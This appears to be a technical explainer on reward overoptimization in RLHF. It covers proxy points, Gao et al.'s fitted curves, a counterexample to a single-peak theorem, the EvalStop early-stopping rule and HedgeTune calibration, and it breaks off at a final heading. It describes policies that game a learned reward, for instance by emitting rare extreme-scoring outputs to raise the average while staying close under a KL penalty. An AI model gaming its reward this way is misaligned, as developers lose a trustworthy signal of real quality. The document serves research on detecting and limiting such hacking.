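# Finding where a proxy reward stops helping, by evaluations alone, within one reinforcement-learning run

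## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and the case for searching within one run

Reward overoptimization is a failure of machine-learning systems that learn by trial and error to raise a numerical score. For a while, the behaviour that the score stands for improves too, but past some point it gets worse as the score keeps rising. The score is the proxy reward, and what it stands for is the true objective. The edge is the setting beyond which more optimisation of the proxy lowers the true objective. Developers of language models run into this problem because nobody can read and judge every text a model writes during training, so they train against an automatic judge and occasionally consult a better, slower one. Each consultation gives an evaluation score, which is a noisy, slow measurement of the true objective. Some methods try to find the edge from evaluation scores alone during a single training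 run.

A call centre shows the same pattern. A manager wants customers' problems solved but has no quick way to measure that, so pays staff by the number of calls they close per hour. At first this helps, because people look up answers faster and leave less dead time between calls. Once those savings run out, the easiest way to close more calls is to hang up on customers with hard problems, which still raises the count. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, and it is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The manager also cannot tell from the call count how many calls per hour staff can close before they start hanging up on customers.

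### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. The model is the policy, written π, which gives each possible next token a probability. Training changes the policy to increase its average reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages. First, people compare outputs and say which they prefer. Developers then use those comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that returns one number for a piece of text and is usually a language model with an added output. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers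 output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the outputs' scores, so people prefer an output that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to write text that the reward model scores highly.

Developers usually add a penalty to that last stage to keep the trained policy π close to the starting model π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over outputs y that π produces, of log[π(y)/π₀(y)], and it is zero if the two agree everywhere. If every output that π produces is ten times as likely as it was under π₀, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A KL penalty subtracts λ log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] from the reward for each token a written after text s,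 where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, which newcomers often mistake it for. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but the reward model measures the wrong thing. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

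### The measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first careful measurement of the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the labels and serve as the true objective. It marked the better output in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth for validation. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture.

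They optimized against the proxy using PPO, mostly with the KL penalty set to zero, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n samples n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy of 12 million parameters scored ten answers, the top-scoring one was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred answers, the top one was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, and the gold score fell to −0.34 while the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90. With 30,000 answers, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Individual prompts are erratic in this way, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many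 prompts.

For those averages Gao and colleagues fitted two forms. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold score of the starting policy to zero. Then

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is the rate of early improvement and β is the strength of the decline.

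Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (Gao and colleagues label α/(2β) as the maximum gold score in an appendix caption, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β exp(α/β − 1). When β is positive, both curves bend downwards throughout, so each has exactly one peak. The gold score returns to its starting value at twice the peak's d for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak's d for reinforcement learning.

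The best-of-n form is better supported than the reinforcement-learning form. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The slope of the reinforcement-learning form becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which cannot be right, but they kept the form because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. A more important limitation for a search is that both forms are functions of d, whereas the kind of search considered here sets a value of the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score as training proceeds. Their curves show that a peak also exists along the proxy-reward axis, but do not give its position, which Moskovitz and colleagues call the proxy point.

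Noise in the reward model would not by itself make the true reward fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, selecting harder on the proxy still raises the true reward on average, though by less than the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to drift. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike the reward model's training data, and a rule such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds for that text.

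Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, but they tried only those two sizes. The KL penalty made training settle earlier on the curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping early would, but did not change the curve. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. The measurements do not support this claim, though Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

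### What later work has changed

Experiments since 2022 have found the same rise and fall in performance in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied it in methods such as direct preference optimization, which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these methods still degrade in a similar way at higher KL budgets, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data.

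Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues did not have. In their idealised model, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K. A budget well beyond log M adds no further gain and risks overoptimization, and doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra budget. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gains and log M itself explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact form. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs, and trained no policies.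 The law helps a developer choose a sensible order of magnitude for K, but it does not give the point in a particular run where the proxy stops helping.

The KL penalty has not solved the problem either. *ARMOR* (2026) describes an experiment that resumed training from the best policy found before the decline and tried several strengths of penalty for diverging from that policy. The paper concludes that the penalty was not enough to keep training both stable and improving.

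### Why the edge is hard to know beforehand

The formula for reinforcement learning puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), so the predicted peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. An estimate of the ratio that is too high by 0.2 puts the peak 22% too far out in d and 49% too far out in KL divergence. A developer could estimate the ratio well only by measuring gold scores at many distances, which would take most of the work needed to find the peak directly. The peaks also interact when several reward models are used at once. Moskovitz and colleagues used two proxy rewards and found that the best pair of values differed from the two peaks found by training on each reward alone.

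In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models to write code in environments with a known loophole and recorded the step at which at least half of the outputs exploited it. That step changed with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of outputs per prompt, and it also varied by chance between repeats of the same recipe. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach the 50% mark sooner. Even with five complete runs of the target recipe, the median step differed from the median of five further runs by 23.5% on average. The programs were checked by tests rather than a learned reward model, and the spread of cheating is not the same as a peak in quality. The result is still evidence against relying on one trial run to predict where the proxy will stop helping in the next.

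The signals that training already produces can't replace evaluations. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the training loss and the reward-model score both keep improving while the evaluation score peaks and then falls.

That leaves repeated runs, and the compute they need depends on the size of the model. Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten runs to locate their proxy points with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) puts one run at roughly 240 to 288 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, so ten would take about 2,400 GPU-hours or more. A laboratory can manage that, but a full development pipeline uses far more compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts about 1.4 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning in one such pipeline, or 17% of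 its compute excluding offline data generation. Running that stage ten times would take about 14 million GPU-hours, compared with about 8 million for the entire pipeline on the same basis. Each extra run also needs its own evaluations, which adds labour costs if people do them.

### The argument for a single run

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed avoiding most of this computation by searching within a single training run. The developer picks a threshold value of the proxy reward, trains the policy to reach and stay at that value, and evaluates it. A search rule then uses the scores so far to choose the next threshold. They tried this with the Nelder–Mead method, a search rule from 1965 that needs no derivatives. The approach can find the point where the proxy reward stops helping, and do so with less computation, if five premises hold.

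1. **An edge exists and is the only peak.** A rule that climbs from wherever it starts will settle on the first summit it meets. The two fitted curves have a single summit because of their algebra, and they describe averages in a synthetic setting. A new run with several reward models may have more than one.

2. **The policy can reach a chosen threshold and stay there.** Otherwise the evaluation measures some other point than the one that the search rule proposed, and the rule draws its next step from a mislabelled score.

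3. **The score there depends on the threshold and not on the route.** A single run carries the same weights from one threshold to the next, so a policy may arrive at a proxy reward from below or come back to it after overshooting. The premise requires both to earn the same evaluation score. Gao and colleagues give some reason for doubt: at equal proxy scores, best-of-n and reinforcement learning had different gold scores.

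4. **The evaluations are accurate enough to rank nearby thresholds.** Curves are flat near their peaks. On the reinforcement-learning form, a policy 10% beyond the best d has lost only about 0.5% of the peak gain. Small misses are therefore cheap, but the evaluations must resolve very small differences if the search is to place the edge precisely.

5. **The search costs less than repeated runs.** Moskovitz and colleagues gave their search one run of twice the usual length, where fixing the thresholds beforehand had taken ten runs. The bill has to include the training needed to move the policy between thresholds as well as every evaluation along the way, and the saving disappears if each move takes nearly as long as a fresh run.

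## What the edge is and when there is only one

The first premise is that the true objective rises to a single peak and then falls. Experiments often show that shape, but the only general proof that there can be at most one turning point has a gap, and there are simple counterexamples.

### Defining the edge

Moskovitz and colleagues call the edge the proxy point, θ*, and measure it in units of the proxy reward. If people like a model's replies best when the average reward-model score is 0.6, the proxy point is 0.6, even if training could push the score to 0.9.

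Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, measure the edge in units of optimisation strength. They study methods that select among the outputs of a finished model, and write θ for the setting that controls the selection, such as n in best-of-n. They assume that a larger θ raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. They say reward hacking occurs if some setting θ† gives a higher average true reward than every larger setting, and they define the hacking threshold as the largest such θ†. "Largest" must be a slip, because once the true reward is falling for good, every setting gives a higher true reward than all larger ones, so there is no largest θ†. The smallest such θ† is the peak, and the rest of the paper uses "hacking threshold" in that sense.

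Under their assumption, each θ corresponds to exactly one average proxy reward, so the proxy point and the hacking threshold are the same point on different scales. An output's proxy quantile is the share of the starting model's outputs that score lower on the proxy. The best of n outputs has an average quantile of n/(n + 1), so a hacking threshold of n = 3 in best-of-n is a proxy point at the 0.75 quantile.

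The edge comes after the proxy and true scores begin to diverge. For example, if the proxy score rises by one point per unit of d and the true score follows the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues with α = 1 and β = 0.1, then at d = 2 the proxy has gained 2 points and the true score only 1.6. But the true score keeps rising until d = 5, where it has gained 2.5. A developer who stopped at d = 2 because the scores had diverged would give up 36% of the available gain. Between those two distances, the proxy score overstates the progress, but the true score still rises with it.

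For an idealised policy that maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty, the edge is where the covariance of the true and proxy rewards, among the outputs the policy currently produces, falls to zero. This is because the average true reward changes at a rate equal to that covariance as λ, the inverse of the penalty's strength, grows. Early on, outputs with higher proxy scores tend to be better, so the covariance is positive. At the edge, a higher proxy score no longer goes with a better output. Khalaf and colleagues give a zero-covariance condition of this kind for soft best-of-n, which picks among n samples at random but favours those with high scores.

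### The dialogue experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues looked for proxy points in one small setting. They trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed conversations between people, to read a snippet of conversation and write the next utterance. They used 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

The two proxy rewards were METEOR and an intent reward. METEOR, a machine-translation metric, compares the model's reply with the person's reply in the transcript and gives credit for matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward uses a classifier that sorts utterances into categories such as informing, asking and directing. It is 1 if the model's reply falls in the same category as the person's and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.48 means that 48% of the replies matched. Neither reward is a model of human preferences.

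The true objective was not human judgement either. Moskovitz and colleagues built an evaluation score from six automatic text metrics:

evaluation score = ½ × [(SacreBLEU + ROUGE-2 + BLEU)/3 + (unique-3 + vocabulary size + maximum length)/3]

The first three metrics measure how much the output's wording overlaps with the person's reply. The other three measure diversity by the number of unique three-word sequences, the number of different words and the length of the longest output. The researchers rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, using the range of values they saw across their runs on a single reward.

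The researchers say they chose this score so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, not to model human preferences. This is reasonable for testing a search, because there has to be an edge to find. But the experiment is no evidence of how often an edge exists, because they picked a measure that had one.

The rescaling also affects where the peak falls, because it sets how much each metric counts towards the average. Moskovitz and colleagues took the ranges for rescaling from multiple runs, so a developer with only one run would need to set the scale some other way.

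To find the proxy points, they trained policies with PPO on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds per experiment. On average, the evaluation score rose and then fell as either the METEOR score or the intent score increased. It also rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, all within about 2 nats.

### Two rewards with one joint peak

With two proxy rewards, a developer needs a pair of values, and two separate experiments may not find it, because the proxy point for one reward depends on how the other changes during training. Suppose the true objective is 1 − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)², where x and y are the proxy rewards and both start at zero. The objective is highest at x = 1 and y = 1, but training on x alone also changes y. If y rises by half a unit for each unit of x, the true objective peaks at x = 1.2, because raising x past 1 still moves y towards its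 best value. If y instead falls by half a unit for each unit of x, the peak is at x = 0.4.

Moskovitz and colleagues suspected that this was happening with METEOR and intent, so they used the measurements from all ten single-reward runs to fit the evaluation score as a joint function of the METEOR and intent scores. They fitted a polynomial of degree 10 by least squares. A full polynomial of this kind has 66 coefficients and can vary wildly where there are no data. They therefore estimated the density of measurements across the plane and masked the surface wherever it fell below 50 per square unit. They took the highest remaining point as the joint proxy point. In later training, they used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

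Moskovitz and colleagues predicted the joint point from a fitted surface before any run had reached it, and they call the masking purely heuristic. Training towards the joint values gave better evaluation scores than training towards the separate ones, which supports the predicted location. Their broader claim, that correlation between rewards has a significant effect on proxy points, is based on a single pair of rewards. They did not vary the correlation to see whether the points moved with it.

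The fitted surface also raises a problem for the single-peak premise. Of the threshold searches done within one training run, one ended at a local maximum of the surface and others reached its highest point, so the surface has at least two peaks. A polynomial of degree 10 can easily produce a peak that isn't in the real scores. But the search followed measured evaluation scores rather than the surface and still stopped at the lower peak, so either that peak is real or the search stalled there for some other reason.

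### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how common the decline is in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They used small synthetic environments where a computer can find the best policy almost exactly. These were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares in which an agent moves towards a corner, trees of choices, and random networks of up to 512 states.

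In each environment they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from almost the same as the true reward to almost unrelated to it. For each proxy they computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, which they raised by weakening a term that keeps the agent's choices random. They rescaled the rewards so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, and measured how far the true reward fell from its highest value across these policies to its value at full pressure.

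The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. In most of the rest, it kept rising. The drop was less severe for agents trained mainly for immediate reward.

The 19.3% is specific to the grid of settings tested, and a different mix of environments and proxies would give a different number. It is weak evidence about language models, because the proxies were fixed tables of numbers rather than reward models learned from limited data. But it does show that an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce an edge.

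The measure also does not count peaks, because it only compares the highest true reward with the final one. A curve that falls and then recovers to end at a new high counts as having no drop, and a curve with two peaks before its final decline counts the same as a curve with one.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with a geometry that allows the true reward to have several peaks. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The average reward is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, and the frequencies that a policy can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then turns and follows it. After a turn, the direction that raises the proxy fastest may lower the true reward.

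The true reward can also start rising again after it falls. Suppose a proxy gives equal credit for relevant facts (a), padding (b) and clear layout (c), and training raises all three at the same rate until they reach their limits of 1, 2 and 4, respectively. If the true reward is 3a − 4b + 2c, it rises to 1 by the time facts reach their limit, then falls to −1 because padding does more harm than layout does good. Once padding reaches its limit, only layout still improves, and the true reward climbs to 3. A search that started at the beginning would stop at the first peak and miss two thirds of the reward available at the end.

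### A theorem that promises one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues make a much stronger claim than a prevalence figure. Their Theorem 1 concerns a family of output distributions with density p_θ(x), where x is the proxy quantile. Under two conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as θ increases, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. The first condition is that raising θ makes the higher of any two scores more likely relative to the lower one. The second is that the rate at which log p_θ(x) changes with θ is continuous and increases with x.

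That leaves four possible shapes, which Khalaf and colleagues name as follows:

- **Monotonic improvement:** the true reward rises throughout.
- **Reward hacking:** it rises and then falls.
- **Reward grokking:** it falls and then rises.
- **Immediate decline:** it falls from the start.

Best-of-n meets both conditions. Its density is n·x^(n − 1), and the derivative of the log density with respect to n is 1/n + log x, which increases with x. If the theorem were right, a developer using best-of-n who saw the true reward rise and then fall could be sure of having passed the only peak. Khalaf and colleagues build their calibration method, HedgeTune, on this.

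The theorem is false as the 2025 paper states it. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy score are good, with a true reward of 1. Those between the 80th and 99th percentiles exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worthless. The top 1% are good again, and everything below the median is worthless. The chance that the best of n outputs falls between quantiles a and b is bⁿ − aⁿ, so the average true reward is

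0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| n | Average proxy quantile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.417 |
| 15 | 0.938 | 0.175 |
| 54 | 0.982 | 0.419 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.634 |

The curve falls after n = 3 and rises again after n = 15. A rule that increases n from 1 until the curve falls stops at n = 3, where the average is 0.417, although every n from 54 upwards does better and the average approaches 1. By Khalaf and colleagues' definition, no reward hacking occurs here, because no n does better than every larger n. Replacing the sharp boundaries between good and worthless outputs with steep but smooth slopes would barely change the numbers, so the sharpness does not cause the curve's shape.

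One step of the proof misapplies a theorem of Samuel Karlin, which limits how often an average over p_θ can change sign as θ varies. The theorem requires the function being averaged to be the same for every θ. The proof applies it to the slope of the average true reward, which is the average over p_θ of the true reward multiplied by the rate of change of log p_θ. For any given θ, this product changes sign at most once as x increases, from negative to positive, but it also changes with θ.

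Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim informally in their slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference. They call a method greedy if raising θ makes it more likely to choose a response with a higher proxy reward, and state that any greedy method gives at most one extremum. An informal statement can leave out conditions, but the slides use best-of-n as an example of a greedy method, so the counterexample applies to this version too.

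### What would guarantee a single peak

Karlin's theorem does give a useful result when applied to a function that stays fixed. Let m(x) be the average true reward of the starting model's outputs at proxy quantile x. For any constant c, the average true reward of best-of-n, minus c, changes sign at most as many times as m(x) − c does, and if it changes sign as many times, it does so in the same order. (This needs a stronger version of the first condition in Theorem 1, which best-of-n satisfies.) So if m(x) rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak. The counterexample can have a second rise because its m(x) has two peaks.

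A developer can check this before optimising anything by sampling outputs from the starting model, sorting them by proxy score and evaluating some at each level. The top of the range is hard to check because few outputs score that high. In the example, the second hump covers only 1% of outputs, so a sample of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time.

Only measurement can show whether m(x) has one hump in practice. It had two on a single prompt, the sponge riddle from Gao and colleagues. Averaging over many prompts usually smooths this out, but if half of the prompts have a hump at low scores and the other half have one at very high scores, the average can have both.

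Khalaf and colleagues also offer a quick test for which of the four shapes applies, based on the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the proxy scale. A positive slope at the bottom and a negative slope at the top would mean reward hacking. This test can fail too. Suppose the true reward climbs from 0 at the lowest quantile to 1 at x = 0.1, then declines steadily to 0 at x = 1. According to the test, the average true reward should rise and then fall as n increases. But it falls immediately, from 0.50 for n = 1 to 0.37 for n = 2 and 0.28 for n = 3, because few outputs lie below x = 0.1 and the slope there hardly affects the average.

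All of this concerns selection from a fixed model, but it also applies to the ideal policy that maximises proxy reward minus a KL penalty, because that policy reweights the starting model's outputs in a way that meets the same conditions. A real training run only loosely approximates this policy. PPO updates the weights from limited samples, and the trained policy may never produce some of the high-scoring outputs that the ideal policy would weight heavily. A single hump in m(x) therefore suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that a training run will have a single peak.

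### When there is no peak to find

The true reward may not have a single peak. If it never declines, there is no edge, and the search will keep raising the threshold until the policy can no longer reach it. This doesn't harm quality, but the final threshold then reflects the limit of what training can achieve, and a developer who reads it as a proxy point will misjudge the reward model.

If the true reward declines from the start of training, the best policy is the starting model. Khalaf and colleagues make this point about proxies that always disagree with the true reward. They trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in half of the conditions they added 25% noise to the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. A search can handle an immediate decline only if it evaluates the starting model and can return it. A search that compares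 only trained policies will return the best of those, which is still worse than the starting model.

Whether a curve declines at all can depend on the shape of the proxy's error distribution. Suppose half of the outputs have a true reward of 1 and the other half 0, the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and a selector keeps only outputs with a proxy score above a cut-off t.

Normally distributed errors cause no decline here either. With a standard deviation of 1, the share of good outputs among those kept rises from 76% at a cut-off of t = 1 to 94% at t = 3, and continues towards 100%. If the chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t), the share rises to 73% at t = 1 and stays there at every higher cut-off. Every point on this plateau is equally good, so where a search stops will depend on measurement noise. Under a literal reading of their definitions, the proxy point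 and the hacking threshold would both sit at the far end of a plateau, just before any decline. A developer would usually prefer the near end, which gives the same quality with a smaller change to the model.

Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are rare but not negligible. If every error is at least 1 and the chance of one larger than t is 1/t², the share of good outputs among the selected outputs peaks at 80% at t = 2, then falls to 55% at t = 10 and 50.5% at t = 100. That is almost back to the 50% share among unselected outputs. An output that scores 100 almost certainly does so because of a huge error, and such errors are as common among bad outputs as among good ones. Independent noise can therefore make the true reward fall if its tails are heavy enough. There is still only one peak, so a climbing rule could find it.

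Training a policy on such a proxy causes more problems than selecting with it. Khalaf and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, as finding that RLHF can still lead to reward hacking when the mismatch between the rewards is heavy-tailed.

The same example shows how a policy can get around a KL penalty. About one output in a million from the starting model has a proxy score above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward from 2.5 to more than 12. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08 nats, and its average true reward does not change. Rarer outputs with higher scores would give a larger gain in proxy reward with a smaller divergence.

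In a search over thresholds, a policy can meet a target for the average proxy reward by producing a few extreme outputs and leaving the rest unchanged. Another policy could meet the same target by improving most of its outputs a little, and the two would earn different evaluation scores. Moskovitz and colleagues used two rewards that lie between 0 and 1, so no single reply could move the average far. A learned reward model usually has no such limits, and a developer who wants them has to clip its scores or convert them to quantiles before training starts.

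## Stopping at a decline, or calibrating beforehand

A developer can use evaluation scores more simply, without searching back and forth for a threshold. One option is to train as usual, evaluate now and then, and stop once the scores fall, though this finds only the first peak. Another is to score a batch of the starting model's outputs before training and use those scores to calculate how far to optimise the proxy. However, that calculation is based on the starting model, which training then changes.

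### Stopping after repeated declines

To stop early on evaluation scores, a developer saves a checkpoint at every evaluation, ends training after k consecutive declines and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. If k is 2 and the scores are 60, 66, 71, 69 and 65, training ends at the fifth evaluation and the developer keeps the third checkpoint. The average proxy reward at that checkpoint is an estimate of the proxy point.

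The rule can stop the run only after it has passed the edge. If the scores have a single peak and no noise, training stops between k − 1 and k + 1 evaluation intervals after the peak. The extra training wastes compute, but the developer loses little quality because they still have a checkpoint from within one interval of the peak.

EvalStop, by Zhang and colleagues, applies this rule on cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared GPUs. Its main purpose is to free GPUs from runs that are getting worse. It counts a decline whenever a score is lower than the one before, and resets the count to zero otherwise. For RLHF runs, k is 2.

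Because EvalStop compares each score only with the previous one, it can miss an uneven decline. A run with scores of 70, 66, 67, 63, 64 and 60 loses ten points but never declines twice in a row, so EvalStop would let it continue. A rule that counted evaluations since the best score would stop it after the third.

### What the EvalStop simulation measured

Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop on a simulated platform with 64 GPUs, using five random seeds. Each simulation had 200 jobs, of which 80% were RLHF runs and the rest lighter kinds of fine-tuning. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40%, which the researchers call healthy, the score rose until the end, apart from noise. The simulator evaluated RLHF runs after every 15% of training.

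They compared EvalStop with two other rules, one that stops every RLHF run at a fixed point and one that stops a run when its training loss levels off. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were of the declining type, recall is the share of declining jobs the rule stopped, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-declining jobs it stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
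|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop, k = 2 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

EvalStop also shortened the average job completion time by 9.4% compared with the same scheduler without it. The share of GPU time spent on training after a peak fell from 34.5% to 26.9%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the 64.5% as a share of healthy RLHF runs. That cannot be right, because a rule that stops every RLHF run stops all of the healthy ones. The figure makes sense only if the denominator also includes the lighter fine-tuning jobs, which the rule never stops. If only healthy RLHF runs were counted, EvalStop's false-positive rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

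A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues trained no models. The simulator generates each score from a formula that either includes a decline or doesn't, and EvalStop checks for a decline. The high precision and recall therefore show that the rule can separate two families of curves that differ in the feature it checks. The loss rule was also bound to do poorly, because the simulated loss levels off at the same stage in both families. No simulated run has a real dip followed by a recovery, which is the case where stopping at a decline would do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

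### Noise, patience and the evaluation interval

The simulator shows more about how the settings interact. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 in the evaluation scores, EvalStop made no mistakes. At 0.05, its precision was 91.3% and its recall 88.9%, and at 0.12 these fell to 81.1% and 69.6%. The noise was independent from one checkpoint to the next, and Zhang and colleagues expect more false alarms if the errors are correlated or occasionally very large.

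Raising k makes the rule slower to stop a job. On average, it stopped 93 jobs with k = 2, 57 with k = 3, 2 with k = 4 and none with k = 5. With evaluations after every 15% of training, a run that peaks after 55% of training has only about three evaluations left, so four declines in a row are rarely possible. A suitable k therefore depends on the evaluation interval.

For k = 1, Zhang and colleagues report 127 stopped jobs in the text and a results table, but 160 in a figure caption. Stopping 160 would mean stopping essentially every RLHF run, since those make up 80% of the 200 jobs. Only about 92 jobs per simulation were declining, so even if 127 is correct, at least 35 stops were mistakes and precision was at most about 72%. The researchers report no precision for this setting.

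They also varied the evaluation interval. EvalStop saved 24.1% of the planned compute with evaluations after every 5% of training, 9.9% at 15% and 0.7% at 30%. They conclude that frequent evaluation can save more compute than it uses, but 24.1% is more than correct stopping could have saved. Declining runs accounted for a little under 60% of the compute and had 35% of their training left, on average, when they peaked, so stopping each one exactly at its peak would have saved only about 20%. The rule must therefore have stopped some healthy runs, or stopped some declining runs before their peaks.

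One would expect this from evaluating more often without reducing the noise. Neighbouring checkpoints become more alike, so the order of their scores depends more on chance. Three equally good checkpoints will score in descending order one time in six.

### Calibrating on samples before training

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' calibration method, needs no training run. A developer samples outputs from the starting model and gives each a proxy score and a true score. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles and calculates which setting of a selection method, such as n in best-of-n, gives the highest average true reward.

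As before, let m(x) be the average true reward of the starting model's outputs at proxy quantile x. The average true reward of best-of-n is the integral of m(x)·n·x^(n − 1) from 0 to 1. Treating n as a continuous number and setting the slope to zero gives the condition that HedgeTune solves:

∫₀¹ m(x) (1 + n log x) x^(n − 1) dx = 0

The factor 1 + n log x is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n moves probability from outputs below that quantile to outputs above it. At the edge, the average loses as much from the lower outputs as it gains from the higher ones. HedgeTune finds the n at the edge numerically, for example by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, and rounds it to the nearest whole number.

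Khalaf and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand. They make m(x) proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that its maximum is 1. True reward then rises until about the 92nd percentile of proxy score and drops to zero at the top. The average true reward of best-of-n is proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)], which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5, so the best whole numbers are 12 and 13, which tie. The average true reward rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12, and falls to 0.32 by n = 80.

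Soft best-of-n is tuned through λ, which controls how strongly it favours high scores. The paper gives two different conditions for choosing λ. The main text requires zero covariance between the true reward and the proxy quantile across all selected outputs, while the appendix derives that the covariance within each batch of n samples must average zero. The appendix is right. When n = 1, λ has no effect on which output is chosen, so the slope of the expected true reward with respect to λ must be zero, but the covariance across outputs usually isn't.

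A zero slope can also mark the bottom of a dip. Some curves in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments fell or stayed flat as n increased and then rose at high n. On a curve that falls and then rises, the root is the worst setting. HedgeTune also assumes a single turning point, which the flawed Theorem 1 does not guarantee. A developer can easily avoid these problems by using the existing scored sample to calculate the average true reward for every n up to the size of the pool, then choosing the n with the highest average. This works however many peaks the curve has.

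### How well calibration has worked

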